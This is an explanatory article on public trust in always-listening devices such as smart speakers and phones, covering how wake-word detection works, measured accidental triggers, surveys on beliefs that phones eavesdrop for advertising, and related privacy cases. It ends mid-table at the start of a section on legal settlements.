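# Public trust in AI sensing devices: how fears of secret recording and malfunction affect acceptance

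## How always-available sensors work and what trusting them means

An always-available sensor stays on so that a device can react at any moment, whether or not the device stores anything. The best-known example is the microphone in a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo, which takes spoken commands through its Alexa assistant. Phones, watches, baby monitors, bed sensors and wearable recorders also contain such sensors. The sensor has to run before anyone asks the device for anything, and this makes people suspicious. Many think the device secretly records them, others expect it to fail when it matters, and some refuse to have one around. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the device does with the signal.

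Gray's *Always On* (2016), a paper for the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the hardware for always-available sensors to energy-saving co-processors that manufacturers began to build into devices around 2008. Before that, a phone had to keep its main processor awake to analyse sound, which drained the battery.

### From a spoken word to a stored recording

An Echo's microphone is already turning sound into numbers before anyone says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes." Apple wrote in a 2017 account of its "Hey Siri" detector that the microphones in its phones and watches take 16,000 measurements a second. The Echo puts the numbers into a buffer, a short stretch of temporary memory that it keeps overwriting with new sound. Amazon (2018) wrote in a letter to two US senators that this buffer exists only in RAM and that the device never records audio to its own permanent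 storage. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes the snippets that its devices process as "a few seconds" long.

A small neural network works through this sound in search of the wake word, the word or phrase, such as "Alexa", that makes a voice assistant start handling speech as a command. It produces no transcript. Amazon (2019), in a second letter, explained that the detector only matches acoustic patterns. Apple's account gives the mechanics. Software cuts the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and feeds the network some twenty frames at a time. For each moment the network returns probabilities for about twenty classes of sound: the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and all other speech. A further calculation then checks whether the right pieces came in the right order. If *i* numbers the pieces of the phrase and *t* the frames,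 the running score is

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's (logarithmic) score for piece *i* at frame *t*, s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same piece, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the piece before. At every frame the calculation keeps whichever history scores better, so slow and fast speakers can both reach a high total. Unfortunately, someone who says "Hey, seriously" can also reach a high total.

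The device then compares the total with a threshold. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Echo's software and decrypted its traffic to see how this works in a shipped product. The wake-word model took up less than 2 MB and about half of the processor's time, and it scored sounds between 0 and 1. The Echo activated when the score was above 0.57. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it noted a "near miss" without turning on its light or uploading anything. During music or a call, the activation threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the speaker's own noise makes commands harder to pick out.

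Once a sound passes, the light ring comes on and the Echo starts streaming to Amazon's servers. The stream starts with sound from a moment earlier, which is one use of the buffer. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a guide for other manufacturers, specifies 500 milliseconds of sound from before the wake word to help gauge background noise. A more powerful recogniser on the server then checks for the wake word again and stops the stream if it doesn't find it. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, this took one or two seconds, by which time at least a second or two of speech had left the house. If the server confirms the wake word, its software transcribes and interprets the request, sends back an answer, and closes the stream when the speaker seems to have finished.

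Apple, Google and Microsoft also checked wake words on their servers. On recent hardware, Apple now runs all of these checks on the device, without sending the raw signal to company servers.

In 2019 Amazon kept Alexa recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, as of October 2026, owners can have both deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings, in which case the transcripts stay for 30 days. Deletion does not affect order records, for example, or any software that Amazon has already trained on the data. People also review what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions to correct the software's mistakes.

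Follow Up Mode lets people keep talking to Alexa without repeating the wake word, so they need it only to start a conversation. In 2019 customers had to turn the mode on themselves. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, it now turns on automatically on compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, and Alexa may sometimes mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request.

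### Listening, recording, storing and sending

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between these four, and neither do the companies. When the senators asked whether an Echo is always listening for its wake word, Amazon replied that it is "not always listening, but instead is always available". On a page about myths, Amazon says Echo devices are designed to "listen for the sound waves of the wake word". Apple calls its detector "always listening just for its wake-up phrase". All three phrases describe much the same behaviour. Gray thought the colloquial "always on" was no better, because it covers devices that wait for a button, wait for a phrase or transmit all the time.

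Here, listening means analysing a signal as it arrives, recording means making a copy of it, storing means keeping the copy, and sending means passing it to another machine. An Echo waiting for its wake word listens constantly. It records only in the limited sense that its buffer holds a few moments of sound, which it neither stores nor sends.

The four can also occur separately in less obvious ways. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes an optional setting, off by default, that lets a device store recordings without sending the audio to Google. The device may keep up to 20 recordings a day of sounds that nearly activated it, for up to 63 days, perhaps without any sign to the owner. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload such sounds with its light off, but they found the indicator light trustworthy on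 the Echo and, judging from network traffic, on the other assistants they tested.

A device stops listening only when its sensor is turned off. The Echo's microphone button does this by cutting power to the microphones. It is a physical control, meaning one that stops a sensor in a way the user can see or feel.

### The threshold

An accidental trigger is an activation caused by a sound other than the wake word. Researchers have measured how often accidental triggers happen, but invented figures make it easier to see why they happen.

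Suppose a speaker makes one judgement a second for twelve hours a day, or 43,200 judgements, and wrongly accepts one in 20,000. It is right about ordinary household noise 99.995% of the time, but it still wakes by mistake about twice a day (43,200 / 20,000 = 2.16). A stricter threshold might cut these mistakes tenfold, but the speaker would then miss more real commands, probably those from people who speak quietly, from across the room or in an accent that the training data lacked. The table adds a household that gives 30 commands a day.

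| Invented example | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Windows wrongly accepted | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Accidental triggers per day | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| Real commands missed | 2% (0.6 a day) | 8% (2.4 a day) |
| Share of all activations that are accidental | 6.8% | 0.8% |

Real detectors judge overlapping stretches of sound many times a second, so the windows are a simplification, but real detectors face the same trade-off. Apple describes it as a curve on which engineers choose a point. Apple's developers were trying to measure false-alarm rates as low as one a week, or about one error in 300,000 windows in the hypothetical household. Counting errors that rare takes thousands of hours of test recordings.

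The best balance between missed commands and accidental triggers is different for owners and bystanders. An owner notices every missed command but may never notice an accidental trigger. A bystander, a person within a sensor's range who neither owns nor controls it, benefits from a strict threshold and loses nothing by it. The manufacturer sets the default, and on some devices the owner can change it. Google, for example, offers a sensitivity setting for "Hey Google" on its speakers and displays.

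Engineers can also reduce the trade-off. On the iPhone that Apple described in 2017, a small neural network ran all the time and activated a larger one to check possible matches. If a score fell just below the threshold, the phone became more sensitive for a few seconds so that a repeated "Hey Siri" would activate it. The phone also compared the speaker's voice with samples of its owner's voice.

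A check on the server helps in a more limited way. If it caught nine in ten of the accidental triggers in the lenient column, the speaker would respond by mistake only about once in five days, but it would still upload a little speech twice a day. An owner who counted only the mistaken responses would underestimate the uploads.

### Three other designs

Some detectors report only events, such as a fall or breaking glass. They work like a wake-word detector up to the threshold, then send a short message instead of the sound. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices* (2017) gives the example of a city sensor that alerts the police when it detects the sound pattern of a gunshot. But some event detectors can also send audio. When an Echo runs a routine that reacts to snoring or coughing, Amazon neither stores nor uploads audio for it. When the same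 Echo listens for smoke alarms under the Emergency Assist subscription, it can send the sound to the cloud so that the owner can play it on a phone. The owner cannot tell the two apart by looking at the device. Event detectors face the same threshold trade-off as wake-word detectors, but their errors can do more harm, because a false alarm may bring a frightened relative across town and a missed fall may leave someone on the floor.

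A wearable that transcribes all day does not use a wake word. In *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, Malkin, Egelman and Wagner expected voice assistants to move from wake words to continuous listening. The Kapture, an earlier wristband that Gray described in 2016, recorded constantly into a 60-second buffer, from which the wearer could save part of a conversation. Wearables on sale in 2026 turn the whole day's talk into text, and much of that text will be the words of bystanders. These devices have no threshold that keeps most speech out, because customers are paying for the transcript. Any protection has to come after the recording, from where the speech is processed, how long the text is kept and who can read it.

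Other sensors have no microphone and do not ordinarily pick up words. A motion sensor detects the heat of a moving body, a mat under the mattress detects pressure, and a radio sensor detects how a body disturbs the radio waves around it. Software can still use these signals to infer facts that the sensors do not measure directly, such as that someone slept badly or that the house is empty.

These sensors can be hard to distinguish from microphones. Some Echo devices detect presence with ultrasound and, in some cases, wifi signals. Amazon states that the devices send no audio to the cloud for this feature, only a signal that someone is near. But the feature stops working when the owner switches the microphones off, so it evidently uses a microphone.

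### Trust, mental models and acceptance

Trust here means the expectation that a device and its maker will do what they should. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023), a survey of 1,314 British voice-assistant owners, follows Pavlou and Fygenson in defining trust as the belief that the other side will meet people's expectations "without exploiting their vulnerabilities".

This expectation has three parts. Competence means that the device works, so a speaker responds to its wake word and a fall detector detects falls. Benevolence means that it serves the user, which people may doubt when the maker also sells advertising. Integrity means that the maker keeps its promises, such as erasing a recording when the user deletes it. The same incident can damage different parts of trust for different people. An engineer sees an accidental trigger as a lapse of competence, but an owner may see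 it as a lie if they thought the company had promised that nothing would leave the house without the wake word.

That owner's understanding of the device is a mental model, a person's own picture of how something works, which may be wrong. People are mistaken if they believe that the speaker records everything, or that the microphone is off until somebody says "Alexa". Someone with the second view trusts the device because of a belief that the first accidental trigger will disprove. Seymour and Such partly blame the speech interface, because a conversation doesn't show people that a setting exists, as a menu does.

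Trust is also distinct from acceptance, adoption and continued use. Acceptance means being willing to have a device around, adoption means getting one, and continued use means keeping it running. A tenant may accept a flatmate's smart speaker without ever getting one, and a buyer may unplug theirs after a month. Someone else may trust Amazon completely but see no point in owning a smart speaker. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, and the distrust people express doesn't reliably predict sales.

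The research is also geographically narrow. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) counted participants' home countries in 85 papers and found that 94% of those papers drew wholly or mostly on people in North America and Europe.

There are four competing views of this distrust. Some people think the fear of secret recording is mostly mistaken, because the devices don't work the way frightened people imagine. Critics of the companies reply that the distrust is justified by what the devices and their makers have actually done. Others argue that people trust only what they can check for themselves, so promises and privacy pages achieve little. And some think that whether people accept a device depends on whether it does something they want, whatever they fear about it.

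## The view that the fear of secret recording is mostly mistaken

People who hold this view can point out that an Echo waiting for its wake word neither stores nor sends what it hears. But the fear they most often have to answer is about phones. Someone mentions a tent over lunch, sees an advertisement for tents that evening, and concludes that the phone was listening. This is the best-studied belief about secret recording. Researchers have also looked for the recording itself and so far have found no good evidence that it happens on any scale.

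Facebook, Google and Apple have all denied secretly recording people. BGR's *Yes, Your Phone Is Spying On You And These Researchers Proved It* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, rejected the idea before Congress in 2018. These denials are weak evidence on their own, because a guilty company would presumably say the same.

The practical arguments are better. *Is My Phone Listening in?* (Kröger and Raschke, 2019) collects them along with the replies. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, argued that constant eavesdropping would take too much processing, battery and storage to be feasible. Sceptics add that advertisers would struggle to interpret stray remarks without knowing the speakers, and that a company would ruin its reputation for data it hardly needs.

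Rough arithmetic suggests that constant secret recording would use a lot of data. Speech compressed to 8 kilobits a second, a very low rate, takes up about a kilobyte a second. A phone that uploaded sixteen hours of it a day would send 58 MB daily, or 1.7 GB a month. With billions of phones in use, somebody would have noticed uploads of that size.

### Who believes it

In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) report a spring 2023 survey of 886 adults who used a smartphone daily: 300 in the United States, 293 in the Netherlands and 293 in Poland. They recruited participants through commercial online panels, with quotas to match each country's population. They told participants that people sometimes receive an advertisement for something they have just talked about, and asked whether this had happened to them. Participants then explained in their own words how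 they thought it worked, before rating a list of explanations.

| | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received such an advertisement | 78% | 67% | 53% |
| Thought eavesdropping a somewhat to very likely cause | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| Named eavesdropping unprompted (among those who had received one) | 47% | 20% | 28% |
| Average rating of eavesdropping (higher means likelier) | 4.69 | 4.02 | 4.23 |
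| Average rating of "my prior online activities" | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.58 |

The belief looks less firm in the rest of the table than in the 72% figure that makes headlines. Far fewer people brought up eavesdropping before they saw it on a list, though the unprompted figures are probably somewhat low because they exclude answers that only hinted at it. In all three countries, people gave their own earlier online activity a higher average rating than eavesdropping. Americans gave their highest rating to the idea that the conversation had made the advertisement stand out. Many believers, then, already accept the sceptics' explanations and also think the phone is listening.

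Segijn and colleagues chose Poland partly for its history of state surveillance, but Poles were barely more likely than the Dutch to suspect their phones of eavesdropping. The researchers suggest that Europeans may be less suspicious than Americans because they assume EU privacy law forbids it.

In every country studied, people believed more strongly if they had received such an advertisement themselves, if it had happened often, if they had heard of it happening to others, and if little time had passed between the conversation and the advertisement. Belief also rose with "conspiracy mentality", a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, with correlations of 0.38 in the United States, 0.37 in the Netherlands and 0.28 in Poland (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People who called themselves good with technology were no less likely to believe.

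The link with conspiracy mentality supports only limited conclusions. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 14% of the variation in belief. One of the five statements on the scale is that organisations "closely monitor all citizens", and anyone who has read about online advertising might agree with that. Segijn and colleagues also point out that a survey taken at one moment can't separate cause from effect. Frequent coincidences may persuade people that their phones listen, or people who already think so may notice more coincidences.

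Social media probably contributes to the belief. An earlier paper from the same survey, *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024), found that social media was one of the main ways people heard about these advertisements and the place where they most often saw them.

In a 2021 British poll, the level of suspicion depended heavily on the question. According to YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it's likely that their device is actively listening*, 66% of Britons had noticed an advertisement for something after talking about it. Only 22% put this down to eavesdropping, while 39% blamed their browsing history or other personal data. Yet about 60% of smartphone owners thought it fairly or very likely that their phone listened to them unprompted. Most people who suspect their phones seem not to consider eavesdropping the main reason for the advertisements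 they see. Among those aged 18 to 24, 34% blamed eavesdropping, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over.

### How the advertisements arise without a microphone

When an ad matches a recent conversation, the simplest explanation is that the person searched for the product and forgot. Someone who looked at tents three weeks ago may not remember it, but the advertising company still has a record of the search. People also talk about what interests them, and advertisers choose their targets by interest, so ads will often match conversations even when the phone records nothing.

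Other people's behaviour also reveals a lot. The friend at lunch may have been the one who searched for tents. The University of Minnesota's *The Silent Eavesdropper*, a profile of Segijn's work, mentions searches by people in the same area as a possible cause. A few of the American respondents had worked out a similar explanation themselves.

Phones supply plenty of data for this sort of matching. Pourali and Mannan (2026), in *Panoptes*, tested 15,456 popular Android apps and found that 13,068 of them connected to the internet in the background. Of those, 10,524 sent information that companies commonly use for tracking, such as GPS coordinates, the name of the wifi router or a list of the other apps on the phone. Two phones that report the same router at the same hour have probably been in the same room. Advertisers can also buy data from outside the phone, including credit card records.

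Chance also produces more matches between conversations and advertisements than most people expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees 50 advertisements a day and talks about 10 of the 2,000 kinds of thing that advertisers promote. If the advertisements were completely random, each would have a 1 in 200 chance of matching something from that day's conversation. That makes a match about every four days, or about 90 a year. Someone who noticed only one in ten would still have nine to tell others about, and people don't tell others about the roughly 18,000 advertisements that didn't match. Nine is enough to reach the highest answer that Segijn and colleagues offered on their frequency question, "more than 5 times" in the past year.

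Memory and attention make matches between conversations and advertisements feel more striking than they are. A conversation about tents makes the next tent advertisement easier to notice, an effect that psychologists call priming. The advertisement can also come first. Someone half-notices it, brings up camping at lunch without knowing why, and is surprised to see the advertisement again.

Some stories are harder to explain this way. Respondents told Segijn and colleagues about advertisements for products too obscure to be a coincidence, or about an advertisement that appeared two minutes after the conversation. Kröger and Raschke mention people who saw advertisements unlike their usual ones, for things they were sure they had never searched for. A friend's search or a shared location could account for many of these. But the owner usually can't find out why a particular advertisement appeared,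 so these explanations are as hard to check as secret recording.

### The test of 17,260 apps

A more direct approach is to watch what phones send, as Pan, Ren and colleagues at Northeastern University did in *Panoptispy* (2018). They collected 17,260 Android apps from Google's store and three Chinese app stores, then scanned each app's code for permission to use the microphone or camera and for commands that would use them. About 44% of the apps asked for permission to record audio.

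The researchers then picked the 9,100 apps that seemed most able to leak recordings and ran them on ten real phones. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app, up to 5,000 times, for at most 16 minutes. The researchers routed each phone's traffic through their own server, decrypted it, and searched it for the byte sequences that mark the start of an audio, image or video file. They also planted a few files on each phone, including an audio clip, to catch apps that stole existing recordings. To check the method, they wrote an app that uploaded media on purpose, and recovered everything it sent except raw, uncompressed audio.

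The researchers found no app sending out audio, but they found 21 cases of apps sending images or video and judged 12 of these to be leaks. The delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded its own screen from the moment the user opened it and sent the video to the analytics company Appsee. One video included the user's postcode. At the time, Android apps needed no permission to record their own screens.

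"We didn't see any evidence that people's conversations are being recorded secretly," David Choffnes, one of the researchers, said in Gizmodo's *These Academics Spent the Last Year Testing Whether Your Phone Is Secretly Listening*. The team refused to say that they had disproved it, and they had good reasons:

- An app could turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text. Two voice assistants in the test, Hound and Robin, openly worked this way.
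- The researchers didn't examine what apps sent from the background, and they tested no iPhones.
- The program couldn't log in to accounts, so it never reached parts of some apps.
- An app that disguised or separately encrypted its recordings could have escaped the search.

The biggest gap in this evidence is transcripts, which could be too small to have been checked. The researchers opened every upload of 100 KB or more by hand and found no hidden media, but an hour of steady talk at 150 words a minute comes to about 9,000 words, or about 50 KB of plain text.

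Gizmodo also reported a more basic problem. For the first few months, the phones sat near students chatting in the lab. But the phones made so much noise that the researchers moved them into a closet, where there was little conversation to pick up. Choffnes's team said that next time they would play a podcast in there.

Still, if popular apps had been routinely uploading recordings while people used them, a test of 9,100 apps should have caught some. The test could have missed eavesdropping by a company that took some trouble to hide it.

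### Whether anyone could do it unnoticed

Kröger and Raschke argue that a company could record people secretly. They accept that nobody has found evidence of large-scale eavesdropping, but they object to headlines that treated the Northeastern test as a refutation. They think the test would have caught only "highly unsophisticated" attempts.

Most of their case is an answer to the argument that eavesdropping would take too much data and processing power. The phone could record at low quality, or only at certain times and places, and do much of the processing itself, so an eavesdropper wouldn't have to upload everything. It could wait for a word such as "love" or "enjoyed" and analyse only the speech around it, instead of trying to recognise millions of product names. Somebody has already patented this method for targeted advertising. Sixteen hours of talk would come to less than 1 MB a day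 if sent as text, instead of 58 MB as audio. This seems right, and phones have become much better at recognising speech since 2019, so the argument is weaker now than when García Martínez made it.

They also doubt that permissions offer much protection. In one survey of 308 Android users, only 17% paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Some apps have abused the microphone in ways few owners would expect. Pan and colleagues cite a study that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons. Shops and broadcasters play these sounds, which are too high for people to hear, so that apps can track where people go and what they watch. The apps weren't designed to capture conversations, but they did use the microphone for tracking, often without properly telling the owner.

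Their suggestion that apps could eavesdrop through a phone's motion sensors is less convincing. These sensors do pick up some vibrations from speech, and apps could read the sensors without asking permission. But in the experiments, researchers recognised only a few set words played through loudspeakers, and in one experiment the loudspeaker stood on the same surface as the phone.

All of this shows that secret listening is possible, but Kröger and Raschke say they can't estimate how likely it is or whether it would be profitable. Their argument is also hard to disprove, because the better an eavesdropper hides, the less a failure to find one counts against it. A scheme on the scale people imagine would have to involve app makers, advertising networks and many employees, yet stay secret from everyone who would like to expose it. That doesn't rule it out, but it makes it a much less likely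 explanation than forgotten searches and location data, which certainly exist.

*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a literature review, goes further and concludes that devices "can, and in some documented cases do, surreptitiously record private conversations". Its evidence mostly concerns voice assistants that wait for a wake word, microphones that intruders could exploit, and hardware that raises the risk of unintended recording. These are real problems, but they don't show that anyone records conversations to choose advertisements.

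### The "Active Listening" affair

For a while, one company's marketing seemed to confirm the fear that devices secretly record conversations. In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing company, began selling local businesses a service called Active Listening. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes its sales presentation on a blog: "Smart devices capture real-time intent data by listening to our conversations." According to IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening AI Ad Service*, the marketing material promised to capture "every casual conversation between two consumers". When the presentation came to light in 2024, Willison guessed that Cox had invented an exciting name for ordinary targeting and then got carried away with the metaphor.

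In May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced settlements with Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. Its complaints alleged that the service didn't listen to anyone or use any voice data. According to the complaints, the firms were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup, and the lists didn't reliably cover the areas that customers had paid for.

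Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, to compensate the businesses that had bought the service. The FTC made the orders final on 26 August 2026. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the orders last for 20 years and forbid the firms to misrepresent how they collect or use voice data, including transcripts. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has tested them. But a company accused of selling a fake service would have had a strong reason to show that the service worked, if it did.

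The affair therefore removes the best piece of evidence that phones listen for advertisers, but it doesn't make the industry look trustworthy. Cox evidently thought that eavesdropping would appeal to advertisers, and some businesses paid for the service. The firms also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting their apps' terms of service. The FTC rejected this claim and added that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

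The public understandably believed what a marketing company was telling its own customers. *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), written by an advertising lawyer for Advertising Law Updates, traces the belief partly to two decades in which Silicon Valley presented itself to advertisers as all-knowing.

### Recording for other reasons

Even if no phone has ever listened to people to choose an advertisement, devices may record them for other reasons. Smart speakers upload speech after accidental triggers. Advertisers can also use what people deliberately say to an assistant, as *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) found with Alexa. Spyware can also record people through their phones. Kröger and Raschke mention more than 100 Israeli servicemen whose phones were infected with software that let outsiders control the cameras and microphones.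 Few phone owners are likely to be targeted this way, but a journalist or an activist might be.

The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against the belief that companies routinely record ordinary conversations to sell things. It does little to answer the broader worry that companies know too much, because it relies on the same tracking that many people object to. Choffnes told Gizmodo that other tracking gives companies "just as comprehensive a view of you" as the camera or microphone would. Someone who learns that the tent advertisement came from a friend's search and a shared wifi router understands better how the advertisement reached them, but has no obvious reason to trust the phone more.

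## The view that distrust is earned

People who hold this view cite accidental triggers, which researchers have measured, along with what companies did with recordings and what they failed to tell customers. They think it is sensible for anyone who knows this history to doubt the companies' next promise. Their argument doesn't depend on showing that phones listen for advertisers.

### Counting accidental triggers

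Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They fixed a light sensor to each speaker's indicator light so that a computer could log every activation. Then they played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long: five television series, four news programmes, three collections of people reading aloud, and recordings of real dinner parties.

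The researchers played all the audio twice. When a speaker lit up, they replayed the ten seconds around that moment ten more times to see whether the sound would activate it again. Two reviewers then checked the video separately to confirm that nobody had said the wake word, and excluded triggers caused by closely related words such as "Alexander" and "Amazonian". That left 544 accidental triggers, all but 24 of them on the speakers with English wake words.

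| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours | Hours of audio per trigger | Triggers in the 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 | 7 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 34.7 | 1 |

Many of the mistakes are easy to understand because the phrases sound like the wake words. "A lesson" activated Alexa, "OK, cool" activated Google's speaker and "a city" activated Siri. About six hours of environmental noise triggered nothing, although a ringing phone and a car horn in the television series each triggered an activation once. Most of the triggers on the Amazon and Google speakers were repeatable, with about three quarters working in at least four of the ten replays.

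The dinner party samples come closest to ordinary home life, and most smart speakers triggered by accident less often with them than with television. The researchers think this is because the dinner party samples contained fewer spoken words. In many homes, a television left on all evening may cause more accidental triggers than the people watching it.

The server's second check stopped only about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word, but Microsoft's server let through just 8 of 197. When the server also accepted a false trigger, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more, instead of one or two. The split between triggers the server stopped and those it let through is approximate, because the researchers had to judge it mostly from how long the light stayed on.

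### How long the speakers record

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, looked more closely at what happens after a false activation. They played 134 hours of Netflix shows to smart speakers, twice in the US and twice in the UK. They filmed the speakers' lights, recorded the network traffic and checked the logs that Amazon and Google show to owners.

A typical false activation lasted four seconds or less, but one in ten lasted at least ten seconds on Apple's HomePod, nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and eight seconds on an older Echo Dot that used the wake word "Echo". At 150 words a minute, a person says 25 words in ten seconds, which could easily include a diagnosis or a complaint about a named colleague.

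The press made these activations sound more frequent than they were. Fortune (2020) reported between 1.5 and 19 a day, based on preliminary results that the researchers later replaced. In the final results, Dubois and colleagues found that the speakers that activated most often averaged 0.40 activations an hour across all the shows, or about ten a day if the television stayed on all day. Even this slightly overstates the rate for one evening's viewing, because a sound counted if it woke the speaker in either of two playings. The paper's headline figure, 0.95 an hour, is for the single combination of speaker and show with the most activations.

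The two studies got very different results for the HomePod. It was the most reliable of the English-language speakers in the soundproof chamber, with an accidental trigger about every 35 hours, but one of the worst in Boston, with one about every two and a half hours. The teams used different shows and counted differently. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation unless the subtitles contained the exact phrase "Hey Siri", while Schönherr and colleagues left out similar names and tested each sound again. Neither study is therefore a good guide to which brand to buy.

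Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that the speakers were recording constantly or had secret wake words. The speakers' lights and the companies' logs agreed on 96% to 99% of false activations. In four cases a speaker lit up but the log showed nothing, and in three of these the network traffic suggested the speaker had sent audio anyway. Apple and Microsoft gave owners no list of recordings to check. The researchers also couldn't distinguish the HomePod's uploads from its other traffic, so they learned less about that speaker than about the others.

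### Signs from newer devices

These counts date from 2019 and 2020. Two papers from 2026 show that unintended recordings are still a problem, although neither gives an hourly rate for current speakers.

In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) call false activations "a persistent challenge". They tested software that checks a request again after the assistant has transcribed it, and learns from signs of an earlier mistake, such as the user saying "stop". They used 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human labellers judged to be unintended. At a setting meant to protect real commands, an ordinary classifier caught 25% of the unintended interactions and the new software caught 41%, so most still got through. The test set doesn't show how common unintended interactions are in people's homes, but the research suggests that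 Samsung hasn't solved the problem.

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. It had no wake word. Its microphone opened when the wearer touched the screen or the assistant asked a question. Over six months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers collected 3,030 different requests that the assistant couldn't interpret. Of these, 71% were unintended, and many of those were fragments of background speech. The assistant failed to interpret 6–7% of all requests, so probably about one request in twenty was an accident, and removing the wake word evidently doesn't eliminate accidental recording.

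### Faults and undisclosed practices

Dubois and colleagues recount that in 2017 a bug made Google's Home Mini send audio to Google continuously. The best-known Alexa incident came a year later. *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) reports that an Echo mistook a word for its wake word, misinterpreted what followed as a command to send a message, and sent a private conversation to someone in the owner's address book. *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) cites a December 2018 Washington Post report that an Alexa user had received 1,700 recordings of a stranger through "human error".

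There is no sign that anyone at Google or Amazon wanted these faults, so they count mainly against the companies' competence. But the damage also depended on the companies' deliberate decisions, since Amazon could send a stranger 1,700 recordings only because it had chosen to keep them.

In summer 2019, the press reported that companies had assigned staff and contractors to listen to people's recordings to transcribe and label them. Bonifield (2026), in *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*, writes that workers told the broadcaster VRT NWS about private conversations that Google Assistant had recorded by mistake. Apple's contractors regularly heard medical information and intimate conversations, according to a Guardian report described in ConsumerAffairs' *Apple to pay up to $95 million in Siri privacy lawsuit settlement*. Many companies paused their review programmes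 after the uproar, but Amazon still uses human reviewers.

Companies had an understandable reason to have people review recordings. A server that has mistaken "a lesson" for "Alexa" can't reliably detect the error, so a person has to listen. Accidental recordings are therefore especially useful to reviewers, but they are also the ones people least expect anyone to hear. The companies could have explained this before journalists did, and their failure to do so counts against their integrity, even if the reviewers did nothing improper with what they heard.

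Google also failed to tell buyers that the hub of its Nest Secure home alarm system contained a microphone, as Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*. Someone who had decided to keep microphones out of the house could have bought a Nest Secure without knowing it had one. The microphone's presence doesn't show that it recorded anyone, but the omission makes a specification that lists no microphone less reassuring, whoever made the device.

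### Advertising and other uses of recordings

Some practices that people object to are deliberate policies, such as Amazon's old default of keeping recordings until the customer deleted them. People outside the company may also want stored recordings. Seymour and colleagues mention that police tried to use Alexa recordings in a murder trial.

A 2022 study of the Alexa ecosystem by Iqbal and colleagues found that Amazon used people's interactions with its speaker to infer their interests and target advertisements at them. Someone who asks Alexa for a pasta recipe may not realise that the request could affect the advertisements they see. According to Khatun and colleagues, the study also found that more than half of the apps available through Alexa had no privacy policy on the page where people install them.

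In its response to the government's 2023 case, Amazon wrote that it never sells customers' personal data and doesn't show interest-based advertisements to children in its Amazon Kids service. Neither statement contradicts what Iqbal and colleagues found, because a company can use personal data to choose which advertisements an adult sees without selling the data.

This is very different from using overheard conversations. Critics sometimes cite Amazon's patent for "voice sniffing", a method of searching background speech for words that could help choose advertisements. The German digital rights group Digitalcourage criticised the patent when it gave Alexa one of its Big Brother Awards in 2018. But *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* notes that Amazon's terms at the time allowed audio transmission only after the device detected its wake word. The patent shows that Amazon had considered the idea,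 but not that any Echo has used the method.

The system that keeps an Echo from responding to commercials that say "Alexa" can also collect information about what people watch on television. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, short codes that identify particular sounds, mostly from Amazon's own commercials. When a commercial matches one of these fingerprints, the Echo ignores it. The Echo also regularly reported these matches to Amazon. The researchers worried that Amazon could combine them with matches made on its servers to build a profile of what people watch, though they didn't find that it had.

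### Three legal cases

The US government sued Amazon over Alexa, and device owners sued Apple and Google over accidental recordings. All three cases ended in settlements.

| | Amazon | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
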